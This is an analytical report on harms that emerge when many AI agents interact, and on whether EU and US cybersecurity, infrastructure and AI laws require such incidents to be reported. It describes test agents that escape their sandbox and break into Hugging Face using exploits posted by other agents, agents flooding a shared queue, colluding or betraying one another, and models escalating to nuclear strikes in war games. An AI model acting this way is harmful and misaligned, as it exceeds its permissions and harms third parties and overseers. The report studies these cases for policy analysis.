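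If the lake holds *h* tons, the largest sustainable catch is the highest *x* for which

2 × (*h* − *x*) ≥ *h*

Five agents can each take 10 tons of fish a month from a full lake of 100 tons indefinitely, because the remaining half doubles before the next month. Each agent then catches 120 tons over the year that the simulation lasts. If each takes 12 tons a month instead, the lake falls to 40 tons and recovers to 80, then falls to 20 and recovers to 40. In the third month, each agent takes 8 tons and the lake is empty. Each has caught 32 tons instead of 120.

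The other two scenarios, in which shepherds share a pasture and factory owners pollute a shared river, use the same arithmetic. Piatti and colleagues ran each scenario five times per model. GPT-4o did best, but it sustained the resource for all twelve months in only 8 of 15 runs. Eight of the 13 models in the main comparison never sustained it that long in any run, and several used it up in the first month.

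A group that had learned restraint was still vulnerable to a newcomer. When a fifth agent that cared only about its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents after three months, the share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. The average agent's total catch, or its equivalent in the other scenarios, fell by almost half.

Overuse was 21% lower when the agents could talk. The agents also lasted longer when their prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everybody did the same. *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) describes a version of this prompt that gave each agent the sustainable total and warned that the resource would shrink if everyone exceeded it. The prompt's effect supports Piatti and colleagues' explanation for most of the failures, that the models couldn't work out how taking too much would affect the group in the long term.

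These were models from 2024 or earlier, and newer ones are much better at such reasoning. But Anthropic's 2026 study suggests that the problem persists. In the study, agents managed queues of jobs on a system with limited bandwidth. When they had no other way to coordinate, they wrote programs that requested a place up to 30 times a second. In one run, they sent 2.4 million requests and the system accepted 117 jobs.

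A single agent that did this might have finished its work without much trouble. The system became overloaded because so many agents did the same thing, much as the sellers in Anthropic's game had all charged the same price. In another of Anthropic's games, the agents could talk to one another, but they all chose the same strategy and then betrayed one another at the same time.

This is a simple example of the attribution gap. The remedy is often simple too if somebody controls the resource. The owner of a queue, for example, can limit each user to one request a minute. Governments do something similar with fishing quotas, which apply regardless of the skipper's intent. But nobody owns all the restaurant tables in a town, so no one is in a position to limit how many AI assistants reserve.

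### Alliances at another agent's expense

Agents competing for a scarce resource may also form alliances. In *Emergent Social Intelligence Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had three agents, A, B and C, share one graphics processor. Each had to run a six-hour stage and then a four-hour stage, so they needed 30 hours in total. The first 20 hours cost $30 each. After that the rate rose to $150 an hour, which none of the agents could afford. They took turns in the order A, B, C, except that an agent that had just finished a stage could move one of the others to the front of the queue.

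In four of six trials, A used this power after its first stage to help C, and it never helped B. C often returned the favour, explaining in one case, "By reciprocating, I solidify a powerful alliance." When the favour was free, A and C tended to use up all 20 cheap hours and complete their jobs, while B failed. When the favour cost $80, the alliance ended after A had finished.

Huang and colleagues count B's exclusion as a failure, which is debatable because the alliance completed two jobs and taking turns would have completed none. If the agents had taken turns, each would have run its six-hour stage, leaving two cheap hours, and none could have afforded to finish. To forbid such alliances, a lawmaker would have to decide who was entitled to the cheap hours.

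Another experiment in the paper shows a clearer failure to cooperate. The agents had to divide up a set of necessary tasks, some of which offered little reward for the effort. In 9 of 18 trials, they hadn't covered every task after five rounds. The paper also reports that warnings and appeals to fairness often failed to change the agents' behaviour when they could still gain by being unfair. Six or 18 trials are too few to estimate rates reliably, but the finding is consistent with the case for limits that agents can't avoid by arguing.

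Letting agents communicate more can prevent some harms and worsen others, because communication makes a group more effective at whatever it is trying to do. Communication reduced overfishing in GovSim and allowed agents to end the conflict over the program, but it also helped Anthropic's sellers fix prices. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* describes how OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026 using exploits that other agents had posted on a shared message board.

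### Language models as heads of state

Some experiments have put language models in charge of simulated countries. In an early one, Rivera and colleagues (2024) had copies of the same model run eight nations over two simulated weeks. They tested five models, and all of them escalated to some degree. In rare cases, the simulated nations used nuclear weapons.

Newer models are more sophisticated but hardly more peaceful. In *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026), GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers. Each pair of models played six games, and each model played one game against a copy of itself, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

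In every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's next move, and chose a public signal and a private action. The signal didn't have to match the action, so a leader could promise restraint while preparing to attack. Both sides acted at the same time, choosing from 30 options that ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. The options were described in words and were not numbered or ranked. Occasionally, the simulation replaced a leader's choice with a more aggressive one, and only that leader knew it was an accident.

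An accident is much more dangerous if each side answers aggression with more aggression. Payne's results suggest that the models often did this. Threats led to counter-escalation more often than to compliance. Full-scale nuclear attacks were rare but did happen. The models sometimes reduced the level of violence, but none ever chose to give way or withdraw, even when losing badly.

Deadlines made a big difference to how the games went. GPT-5.2 lost all three of its open-ended games against Claude Sonnet 4 and won all three that had a time limit. Payne also describes a model that appeared passive in open-ended games but would launch a strategic nuclear attack to avoid losing at a deadline. A ministry that tested this model only in open-ended scenarios would have wrongly concluded that it was passive.

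War games differ from real policymaking. No government is known to have given a language model the power to launch missiles, and officials could reject the suggestions of a model that advised them. The design of the games may also have encouraged aggression. Every game produced a winner and 18 of the 21 ended in a knockout, so compromise may have seemed likely to lead to defeat. The models may also have detected that no lives were at stake and chosen bolder moves as a result.

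Payne accepts part of this, writing that such simulations are useful only if researchers calibrate them against what is known about human reasoning. Payne cites one such comparison, by Lamparth and colleagues (2024), which tested language models and national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts and very sensitive to how the scenario was framed. So the game can't explain all of the aggression, though the experts may also have acted differently than they would in a real war.

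These studies suggest that a model's advice can change sharply with details such as a deadline, though they are weak evidence about how a real crisis would unfold. Such changes matter even if a human makes the final decision, because an official with ten minutes to respond to an attack may have little to go on except the model's recommendation.

Cyber operations may leave even less time for a person to intervene. In an essay published by the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), Boulanin, Blanchard and Lopes da Silva imagine one state using an AI agent to break into networks and another using one to defend them. The attacking agent might learn that more aggressive methods gain more access, while the defending agent might learn that striking back works better than blocking. Without human oversight and a de-escalation procedure, the agents could keep escalating their attacks,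 with real-world consequences. This scenario is hypothetical, but it doesn't require a model to be in charge of a country.

### Which rules cover escalation between states?

General international law applies to states whether or not they use AI. The UN Charter forbids them to use force against one another, and a state is normally responsible for what its armed forces do, even if software chose the action. Once somebody has traced an attack to a state, legal responsibility is therefore easier to assign than it is between companies.

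A state may generally use force in self-defence only after an armed attack, which the International Court of Justice distinguishes from lesser incidents by its scale and effects. Two states' cyber agents could exchange hundreds of intrusions that all stayed below that threshold. Some of the intrusions might still be unlawful, for example as interference in another state's affairs, but international law would mostly apply to each one separately, and the escalation as a whole has no clear legal status.

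The EU's AI Act excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, including those of private contractors. A company that sells the same language model to civilians and to a defence ministry still has its ordinary duties under the Act, so some of its safety testing might benefit the ministry too. But the Act doesn't regulate how the ministry uses the model, and it doesn't cover an AI adviser built only for generals. Lawmakers created this scope gap on purpose, since EU countries regard national security as their own responsibility.

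The main American rule is the January 2023 version of a Defense Department directive on autonomy in weapon systems. It requires that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must review many autonomous weapons before development and again before use. The directive also requires realistic testing to reduce the chance that a weapon will attack something by mistake.

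The directive doesn't cover a program that drafts options for a president, because it defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention. It also excludes cyber capabilities, so it wouldn't cover the agents in SIPRI's scenario.

Even if the directive covered advisers, human judgment might be a weak safeguard against escalation. An officer who approves each strike on a model's recommendation has formally exercised judgment every time. If officers on both sides do this, the models' recommendations could still escalate the conflict.

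The voluntary declarations are broader. More than 50 states have endorsed the American-led 2023 Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy. It covers military AI in general, which American officials say includes decision-support systems as well as weapons. States that endorse it pledge to have senior officials oversee high-consequence uses, to test their systems, and to be able to switch them off if they behave in unintended ways.

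An early version, from February 2023, also included a call for states to keep humans in control of every action critical to "informing and executing" decisions about nuclear weapons. The word "informing" would have covered advisers like those in Payne's games. The final version, from that November, left the sentence out. Around 60 states endorsed very similar wording in Seoul in September 2024, but China didn't. Two months later, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. That promise is narrower, because a leader could keep it while relying heavily on a model's advice.

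The rules that mention advisory systems are voluntary, and the directive, which binds the American military, covers only weapons. A government may well follow a voluntary declaration, since it doesn't want its own systems to start a war. But the declarations make each state responsible for its own systems, while escalation depends on how both sides' systems respond. SIPRI's essay observes that no framework requires or even enables AI laboratories to test how their agents behave with those of other companies. Such a test would be much harder for rival armies to arrange, because each would have to show the other how its system responds to an attack.

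## When do cybersecurity and infrastructure rules count such an event as an incident?

Cybersecurity rules count an event as an incident if it compromises the data, systems or services of an organisation they cover, and they require a report only if the incident is serious enough. A break-in by another company's AI agents counts as an incident. If agents overload a service they have permission to use, the operator may have to report it in the EU, but probably not in the United States. If agents use up a scarce resource while the website offering it keeps working normally, none of the main cybersecurity rules applies. Some infrastructure rules are broader, but they cover fewer organisations.

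### Four reporting rules

Incident reports let an authority warn other organisations, send help and learn which attacks and failures are common. The broadest European rule is *Directive (EU) 2022/2555* (2022), known as NIS2, which covers sectors from energy and health to online marketplaces. Banks, insurers and other financial firms report under the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025.

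In the United States, the Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act (CIRCIA) will require reports from companies in 16 sectors once the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) completes the detailed rule. The SEC already requires publicly traded companies to tell investors about serious incidents. The table compares the four rules, using the proposed version of the CIRCIA rule.

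| Rule and its term | Who reports | What harm counts | Threshold | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NIS2: "significant incident" | Medium-sized and large organisations in listed sectors, and some smaller ones | Loss of availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services | Severe disruption or financial loss for the organisation, or considerable damage to others, whether actual or possible | Early warning within 24 hours, fuller notification within 72 hours, final report a month after that |
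| DORA: "major" incident | Financial firms of 20 types | A breach of system security that harms data or the firm's services | Critical services affected, plus either a malicious break-in that may cause data loss or two of six criteria | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, normally within 24 hours of learning of it; update within 72 hours, final report a month later |
| CIRCIA: "substantial cyber incident" | Larger companies in 16 sectors, and some smaller ones | Danger to information or systems "without lawful authority" | Substantial loss of data or systems, serious impact on safety, significant disruption of operations, or a significant compromise through a third party | 72 hours after the company reasonably believes it has happened; 24 hours after any ransom payment |
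| SEC rule: "material" cybersecurity incident | Companies with publicly traded shares | Unauthorised events that endanger the company's systems or information | A reasonable investor would probably consider it important | Four business days after the company decides that it is material |

DORA has the most precise threshold. Under the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/1772* (2024), an incident that affects critical services but involves no malicious break-in is major if it meets at least two of these criteria:

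- Clients and transactions: it affects more than 10% of the service's clients or more than 100,000 of them, more than 30% of the financial counterparties involved, more than 10% of average daily transactions by number or value, or any client that the firm considers especially relevant.
- Reputation: for example, the media report it or different clients complain repeatedly.
- Duration: it lasts more than 24 hours, or a service that supports critical functions is down for more than two hours.
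- Geography: it has an impact in at least two EU countries.
- Data: it damages data in a way that harms the firm's business objectives or its ability to meet regulatory requirements.
- Cost: the firm loses more than €100,000.

The deadlines, which the European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/301* (2025) sets, are also the tightest of the four.

CIRCIA's reporting requirements are not yet in force. Congress passed the law in 2022, and CISA proposed the detailed rule in April 2024. CISA missed its latest target of September 2026 and sent the final version to the White House for review on 1 October, according to Mondaq's *CIRCIA Rule Advances, Bringing New Cyber Reporting Requirements Closer*. The rule was still pending on 10 November, according to Mascellino (2026) in *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits*. The National Law Review's *CIRCIA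 Final Rule Nears Completion* gives early 2027 as the expected effective date. The thresholds may still change, since CISA held more public meetings in June to hear objections. Fein, Skeath and Leslie (2026), in *CISA Town Halls Signal Key Cyber Rule Changes Ahead*, treat those meetings as a possible guide to the final text.

Mondaq's *Looming Incident Reporting Mandates* confirms that the SEC's rule is in force. A company must decide without unreasonable delay whether an incident is material, and the four-day reporting period starts only after that decision. The company could therefore know about an incident for weeks before it has to tell investors.

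### Harm counted at one organisation

All four rules require a covered organisation to report events that compromise or disrupt its systems if they are severe enough, and severity depends mostly on how the event affected that organisation. DORA's €100,000 threshold, for example, includes the firm's lost revenue, staff costs and compensation to customers, but not losses that customers bear themselves. The firm does have to count how many customers the incident affected.

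An invented example shows how much harm can fall below these thresholds. Suppose a central bank cuts interest rates, and customers' AI assistants at 30 banks in one country all start checking balances and comparing savings accounts. The requests make each bank's payment app fail for 80,000 of its million customers for 90 minutes, which costs each bank €40,000. Newspapers cover the story, so each bank meets the reputation criterion, but it doesn't meet the second criterion needed for a major incident. Although 2.4 million people couldn't pay through their apps and the banks lost €1.2 million, no bank has to report a major incident.

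DORA treats repeated incidents at the same firm as one major incident if they happen at least twice within six months, have the same apparent root cause and together meet the criteria for a major incident. But it has no equivalent rule for small incidents at many firms on the same day. The supervisor would hear about the 30 banks from the newspapers but might well miss a less visible case.

NIS2's wording is broader. An incident is also significant if it has caused, or could cause, "considerable material or non-material damage" to other people or organisations. The reporting organisation needn't have suffered a large loss itself, and the clause could cover damage spread over many victims. But the event must have compromised the organisation's data or services, so the clause doesn't cover the kettle sellers, whose websites worked normally and showed the prices the sellers had set.

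*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/2690* (2024) narrows the clause for cloud providers, online marketplaces, social networks and several similar digital businesses by listing when an incident is significant. Its preamble describes the criteria as exhaustive, although EU countries may adopt stricter rules. The criteria include deaths, serious damage to health and disruptions that affect enough users, but none specifically covers customers' financial losses.

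Electricity companies and hospitals aren't on that list of businesses, so the general wording still applies to them. NIS2's broadest clause is therefore weakest for online marketplaces and cloud services, where different people's AI agents are especially likely to interact.

### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face and harmed its systems. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability, and says it neither instructed nor foresaw the attack. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reported in August that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part.

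The agents gained access to some of Hugging Face's internal datasets and service credentials. Hugging Face analysed more than 17,000 recorded actions and found no evidence that the agents had tampered with the models and datasets it offers to the public, according to ETV Bharat's *Hugging Face Confirms AI Agent-Driven Data Breach, Sparking Cyber Guardrails Debate* (2026). The public learned what had happened in stages:

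- 11–13 July: the agents attacked Hugging Face.
- 16 July: Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion and said it had told law enforcement. It didn't know who was responsible.
- 21 July: OpenAI announced that the agents were its own. It had become aware of the problem only after Hugging Face's disclosure, as Mondaq's *When An AI Agent Escapes The Sandbox* recounts.
- 25 July: Clem Delangue, Hugging Face's chief executive, publicly asked OpenAI for complete records of what the agents had done, as Shah (2026), in *OpenAI rogue agent cyberattack prompts Hugging Face CEO to demand transparency*, reported.
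- 26 August: OpenAI published its technical report, which Washenko (2026), in *OpenAI details the failures that led to Hugging Face breach*, covered the same day.

Three of the four rules in the table did not require Hugging Face to report. DORA didn't apply because Hugging Face isn't a financial firm, and CIRCIA's reporting duty wasn't in force. The SEC's rule didn't apply because neither Hugging Face nor OpenAI had publicly traded shares.

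NIS2 may have applied, because Hugging Face hosts other people's models and can run them on its servers, so it could plausibly count as a cloud provider. For a cloud provider, successful unauthorised access is a significant incident if it is "suspectedly malicious" and could cause severe disruption. Since suspicion is enough, Hugging Face wouldn't have needed to know who was behind the attack or whether anyone had intended it. The agents' access to internal credentials might have been enough by itself, because any suspected malicious action that compromises the confidentiality of data related to a cloud service is significant.

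Data protection law could also have required a notification. In the EU and Britain, a company generally has 72 hours to tell the regulator about a personal data breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put people at risk. According to Mondaq's analysis, these duties are the same whether a person or an AI system broke in. They would have applied to Hugging Face only if the agents reached personal data, and in July the company was still checking whether the agents had affected its customers or partners. Its report to law enforcement wouldn't by itself have satisfied either NIS2 or data protection law.

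OpenAI's position was different because these cybersecurity rules place the duty to report on the organisation that suffers an incident. If the agents had compromised OpenAI's own systems seriously enough, it might have had to report that damage, but not the damage to Hugging Face. Any duty to report what its agents had done would have to come from AI law. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that the EU's AI Act made the incident reportable but may not cover future ones.

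Making the victim responsible for reporting also limits what an authority can learn. Suppose NIS2 applied and Hugging Face sent its full notification on 19 July, three days after its public statement. Its final report, which must include the likely root cause, would have been due by 19 August, a week before OpenAI published its findings. Hugging Face could describe what had happened on its own servers, but OpenAI held the records of how hundreds of agents had worked together. Unless OpenAI had shared those records privately, the final report would have left out how the agents interacted.

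### When the agents have permission

Agents can also cause trouble without breaking into anything, as they did when they flooded the shared queue in Anthropic's experiment. For example, a European website for booking doctors' appointments might have 400,000 users, 30,000 of whom have AI assistants that look for earlier appointments. The site allows these assistants, and each logs in with its owner's account.

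Suppose AI assistants all check a booking site several times a second for the new appointments that appear each morning, and for 50 minutes its pages take ten seconds to load instead of one. Nobody has attacked the site, but an incident under NIS2 doesn't have to be an attack. It can be any event that compromises the availability of a service, and the Commission's detailed rule treats availability as limited when a service is considerably slower than usual.

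Whether the slowdown is significant depends on what kind of business the site is. If it counts as a cloud service, the slowdown must affect more than 5% of its EU users for over an hour, so 50 minutes isn't enough. If it counts as an online marketplace, there is no minimum duration, and the site would have to report after the first morning.

For these digital businesses, repeated incidents count as one significant incident only if they have the same apparent cause and the company's own losses add up to more than €500,000 or 5% of its annual turnover, whichever is lower. The rule doesn't add up the hours the site is slow, which reach nearly 17 after 20 mornings. A cloud provider could therefore have slow mornings all year without having to report any of them.

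A bank with the same problem would report it under DORA, if at all. An overload can count as an incident under DORA, although the definition looks narrower. *How does DORA define "ICT-related incident"?* (2025), from Germany's financial regulator BaFin, explains that the event must compromise the "security" of the firm's systems. EU law defines security as including the ability to withstand events that threaten a service's availability. The 30 banks in the earlier example therefore probably had incidents under DORA, though not major ones.

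American rules are harder to apply because they depend on authorisation. CIRCIA covers an event that endangers systems or information "without lawful authority", but the assistants have permission from both their owners and the site. If its terms limited automated requests, the site could argue that the assistants had exceeded their permission. Without such a limit, CIRCIA would probably not apply, however slow the site became.

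The SEC's rule similarly requires the event to be unauthorised. The commission has said that an accident can qualify, but requests that a company chose to allow are still hard to describe as unauthorised. A few slow mornings would also rarely matter much to investors.

Now suppose the site adds enough servers to keep its pages fast. The assistants start reserving every appointment they find, in case their owners need one, and cancel most of them at the last minute. People without an assistant can't see a doctor for weeks, while doctors sit in half-empty surgeries. This harms patients far more than a slow web page would, even though the website is working as designed.

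NIS2 would no longer apply, because nothing has compromised the site's data or its service. A lawyer could argue that the appointments are a service offered through the site and have become unavailable, but by that reasoning a concert that sells out online would also be a cybersecurity incident. The clause on damage to others doesn't change this, since it applies only once there is an incident. DORA and the two American rules would not cover the same behaviour at a company within their scope either, because no system has been compromised.

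### Infrastructure rules without a cyberattack

Infrastructure law can be broader because some of it protects the essential service itself, not only the computers behind it. The EU's 2022 directive on the resilience of critical entities covers events that significantly disrupt or could significantly disrupt an essential service, whether the cause is a flood, sabotage or an accident. Operators must normally report such an event within 24 hours. If the reserved appointments seriously disrupted care at a hospital that its government had identified as critical, the hospital might have to report it. The booking website and most individual doctors probably wouldn't have to.

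This would at least tell an authority that patients were going without care. But the hospital would see only empty appointments and late cancellations, and might not know that assistants had made the bookings, so its report could describe the harm accurately without identifying the cause.

Some infrastructure rules prevent harmful interactions before an incident occurs. If thousands of car chargers all start when electricity becomes cheap, the sudden demand can strain the grid, even though charging at that time is sensible for each owner. Since 2022, Britain has required most new home and workplace chargers to wait a random time before responding, up to ten minutes by default. Like a trading halt, the delay works regardless of who caused the problem. Officials could write this rule because they had foreseen the risk and could regulate the chargers before they went on sale, which is harder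 with software that people can download and change at any time.

### Why the thresholds are high

An authority that receives too many minor reports may miss the important ones. Companies made this argument against CISA's proposed rule, saying its definition of an incident would flood the agency with "low-impact reporting", according to Mondaq's *CISA Reopens Comment Opportunity on Cyber Incident Reporting Requirements*. CISA estimated that the proposal would cover about 316,000 organisations. If each sent one minor report a month, the agency would receive more than 10,000 a day.

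Reporting also takes time from the people trying to fix the problem, so DORA limits the first notification to the most important information. *NIS 2 Directive Preamble 101 to 110* describes a similar balance between quick reports that stop an incident from spreading and detailed ones that draw lessons from it. Numerical thresholds also save time, since an engineer can check during a crisis whether an outage has passed 30 minutes but might argue for hours about whether damage to others was "considerable".

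The companies that objected to CISA's proposal also had an interest in doing less paperwork, but their argument is good, because making every slow website reportable would be wasteful. However, a high threshold also excludes reports of harms between systems, which can look minor at each organisation, as in the case of the 30 banks, and look serious only when somebody puts the cases together.

Lowering the reporting threshold wouldn't necessarily help. The supervisor might get 30 more reports among thousands, each listing heavy traffic as the cause, and still not notice that the same behaviour by AI assistants caused all 30 incidents. Someone would have to compare the causes across firms, which is a different job from checking whether each bank handled its own incident properly.

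Voluntary reporting under NIS2 is already a partial alternative. Covered organisations can report near misses and incidents below the threshold, and organisations outside its scope can report too. National authorities also send summaries to the EU's cybersecurity agency every three months, which could reveal a pattern across countries. But the summaries contain anonymised and aggregated data, and authorities may deal with mandatory reports first.

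A voluntary report must also concern an incident, a near miss or a cyber threat. The slow mornings on the appointments site would qualify, but the reserved appointments probably wouldn't. Even then, the site's managers might mistake the slowdown for a surge in demand from real customers and rent more servers.

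## Do laws written for AI cover harms that arise between systems?

Laws written for AI cover only some of these harms. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report serious incidents, but mostly for systems on a list that leaves out nearly all pricing and trading software. This duty has no practical effect before December 2027. The EU and some American states have separate rules for the most powerful models, whatever people use them for. If one company's agents attacked another company, the European rules would probably require a report, but California and New York would usually require one only after a catastrophe.

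### What providers must report under the AI Act

Article 73 of the Act applies to providers of "high-risk" AI systems. A provider is usually the company that develops a system and sells it under its own name. It must tell national authorities about any serious incident, which Article 3(49) defines as "an incident or malfunctioning of an AI system" that directly or indirectly leads to one of four outcomes:

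- a person's death, or "serious harm to a person's health"
- "a serious and irreversible disruption" of the management or operation of critical infrastructure
- a breach of duties under EU law "intended to protect fundamental rights"
- "serious harm to property or the environment"

Paying too much isn't on the list. Harm to property is the closest item, but the European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act*, which explains how providers should apply the article, treats it as damage to a thing. The damage is serious if the thing can no longer serve its purpose, and the repair cost or lost value should exceed 5% of the purchase price. Overcharging a driver €5 for a tank of petrol doesn't damage the petrol, so it doesn't fit this description.

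The word "irreversible" also excludes many infrastructure failures, which is a threshold gap. The draft's examples include contaminated water, lost records that nobody can reconstruct, and equipment that would take years to replace. If several companies' systems reacted to one another and blacked out a region for six hours, the blackout probably wouldn't qualify as a disruption of infrastructure, though it would qualify if somebody died.

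*Article 73* of the EU AI Act (artificialintelligenceact.eu) requires a provider to report an incident once it has established a causal link between its system and the harm, or "the reasonable likelihood of such a link", and at most 15 days after learning of the incident. The limit is 10 days for a death and two for a disruption of infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first, but must then investigate. The article gives it no right to see other companies' records, which it would often need to work out how two systems had reacted to each other.

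### Why pricing and trading software is rarely high-risk

A system can be high-risk because it is a product, or a safety component of one, that EU safety law covers and that needs an outside assessment, as many medical devices do. It can also be high-risk because it has one of the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as screening job applicants, marking exams or scoring people's creditworthiness.

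The only pricing Annex III covers is for individuals' life and health insurance. It doesn't cover share trading or the pricing of goods such as kettles and petrol. Lawmakers wrote the list to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, which a higher price for a kettle doesn't threaten. Most algorithmic collusion therefore falls outside the list, and this gap looks deliberate.

The Act is more likely to reach harmful interactions in infrastructure. Annex III covers safety components used in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity. However, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. Under its preamble, systems intended solely for purposes such as performance optimisation or convenience do not have a safety function.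 Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that a component can still qualify if its failure or malfunction would endanger people or property.

Even that second test may miss harm between systems. If car chargers designed only to save money all start when electricity becomes cheap, they can overload a substation even though none of them has failed or malfunctioned.

The Commission has also drafted guidelines on which systems are high-risk. According to the law firm Paul, Weiss, some systems with an Annex III use can be exempt from the high-risk rules if they do only a narrow or preparatory task, but under the draft, a system made up of agents is assessed as a whole. A provider therefore can't avoid the rules by showing that each agent is harmless alone. Nor can it avoid them with a blanket ban on high-risk uses in its terms of service if its marketing made such uses foreseeable. Assessing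 the agents together helps when one company has assembled them, but when agents from unrelated parties meet in a marketplace, the combined system has no provider.

### A reporting duty with nobody to report

The high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Omnibus, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Its preamble attributes the postponement to delays in writing technical standards and in setting up national authorities.

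Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus postponed only the first three sections of Chapter III and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But the postponed sections contain the rules that decide which systems are high-risk. Until those rules apply, no system legally counts as high-risk, so providers have nothing to report. Latvijas Banka, Latvia's central bank, reads the law the same way and gives 2027 and 2028 as the starting dates for the reporting duty.

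High-risk systems that were on the market before the relevant date will remain exempt from the Act unless their design later changes significantly, although those intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The law firm Cuatrecasas, in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026), explains that a provider that sold even one unit before the date can keep selling the same model under the exemption.

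This exemption suits a product whose risks come from its own design, but a system that interacts with others can become dangerous because the others change. For example, a private company could buy a program in November 2027 to balance an electricity network and run it for ten years alongside ever newer programs. The program's maker might never have to file a report under Article 73.

### Is the draft guidance written for one system and one event?

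The Commission published its draft guidance on 26 September 2025, almost two months after the Act's deadline for the final version, and took comments until 7 November. The Commission planned to develop it further during 2026, according to a notice reposted in the European Office of Cyprus' *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*. In August 2026, Latvijas Banka still listed the guidance as a draft.

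In *EU Regulations Are Not Ready for Multi-Agent AI Incidents*, Fernández Ashman, Anwar and Bieńkiewicz (2026) argue that the draft guidance has a serious loophole. They say it assumes that each incident is a single occurrence caused by one system, so it would miss harm that builds up as systems react to one another. Their examples include German fuel prices, the 2010 Flash Crash and language models that exhausted simulated fisheries. They want the guidance to recognise explicitly that unexpected behaviour can come from interaction between systems. Fernández Ashman and Bieńkiewicz work for the Cooperative AI Foundation, and Anwar is a doctoral student at Cambridge.

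The claim about a single system is overstated. Under the draft, an incident causes a harm if, without the incident, the harm would not, or probably would not, have happened in its concrete form. This includes secondary effects. In one of the draft's examples, an AI system misreads a medical scan, a doctor relies on it and the patient suffers. The draft does not require the second step to involve a person.

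A bank's scoring software might wrongly reject people from one ethnic group, and other banks' software might then reject the same people because it treats each rejection as a warning sign. The first bank's software would have indirectly led to all of the refusals, so its provider would probably have to report them. The draft's test therefore works fairly well for a chain of systems if the chain starts with an identifiable error.

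It also covers harm that two systems cause together. For example, a hospital service that can handle 15 requests a second might fail when two agents each send 10. The service would have kept working if either agent had sent no requests, so each agent is a cause. Both providers would have to report the failure if the agents were high-risk systems and it hurt a patient.

The test breaks down with larger groups. If ten agents each send 10 requests a second to a service that can handle 75, removing any one of them would still leave 90 requests a second, enough to overload it. Under the test, no single agent's behaviour caused the failure, although the ten together plainly did. A regulator could reply that with nine agents the failure would have taken a slightly different "concrete form", perhaps starting a minute later. But a provider that wanted to stay silent would still have a respectable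 argument, which leaves an attribution gap.

Causation matters only if there was an incident. The draft describes an incident as an unplanned deviation in a system's performance, and a malfunction as a failure to work as intended or as the provider's documents describe. A program told to maximise profit that learns to match its rival's prices has arguably done neither, which would be a conduct gap. But the draft also lists "unexpected system behaviour" as an example, which could cover the program. The sentence that Fernández Ashman and colleagues propose would remove the doubt about whether it does.

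Their complaint about single occurrences is stronger. In a footnote, the Commission's draft quotes a definition of an AI incident from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) that covers a "series of events" and "one or more AI systems". The Commission says it wants to align with the OECD wherever possible, but the draft never explains whether a series of small events can add up to a serious incident under the Act.

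Article 73 also sets a two-day reporting deadline for a "widespread infringement", which means a breach of EU law protecting individuals that harms people's collective interests in several countries. Under the draft, such an infringement is reportable only if it is also a serious incident, so the concept only shortens the deadline. A broader reading could have counted harm spread thinly over many people, though it would still rarely cover tacit collusion, which usually breaks no law.

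Better guidance wouldn't cover the critics' most familiar examples, fuel-pricing and trading programs, because they are outside the high-risk list and the Commission can't add to that list by explaining what "incident" means. The critics also overstate the guidance's legal force by calling it binding, since guidance of this kind doesn't bind the courts. Better guidance could still help with systems the Act does cover, such as safety software on an electricity network.

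Fernández Ashman and colleagues also object that the draft offers no way for users, researchers or whistleblowers to report incidents. The Act does let people complain to an authority if they think somebody has infringed it, and the Omnibus lets the Commission's AI Office act on such complaints. But a researcher who notices two lawful systems reacting badly to each other has no infringement to complain about.

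### The complaint about duplicate reports

Financial firms, by contrast, have complained that they may have to report one event several times. A failure in a bank's lending software could be a major incident under DORA (the EU's cybersecurity law for finance), a personal data breach under the GDPR, and a serious incident under the AI Act. Each law has its own form, deadline and authority.

The Act and the draft already largely address this complaint. Under Article 73, providers of Annex III systems who have equivalent reporting duties under another EU law only have to report breaches of fundamental rights. The draft applies this to financial firms covered by DORA and to infrastructure covered by NIS2 (the EU's general cybersecurity directive) or the EU's directive on critical entities. If an AI system at an electricity company caused a blackout, the company would report the blackout under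 those rules. It would make a separate report under the AI Act if, for example, the system had systematically cut power to poorer areas.

Both complaints can be right, because a framework can require three reports of one bank's failure but none of a problem spread across 30 banks. But an exemption meant to prevent duplicate reports may also remove a useful one. The Act exempts providers that have equivalent duties themselves. The draft seems to exempt the whole infrastructure sector, including software suppliers that have no duty to report under NIS2. Under another part of the draft, though, such a supplier should treat a customer's NIS2 incident as a serious incident if the supplier's system caused it and the disruption is irreversible.

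These passages are hard to reconcile, and the conflict matters when harm arises between systems. The electricity company can describe what failed and when, but its supplier is more likely to know why the software responded as it did to another company's program. If the broad exemption prevails, the authority could receive a full account of the blackout but learn very little about the interaction that caused it.

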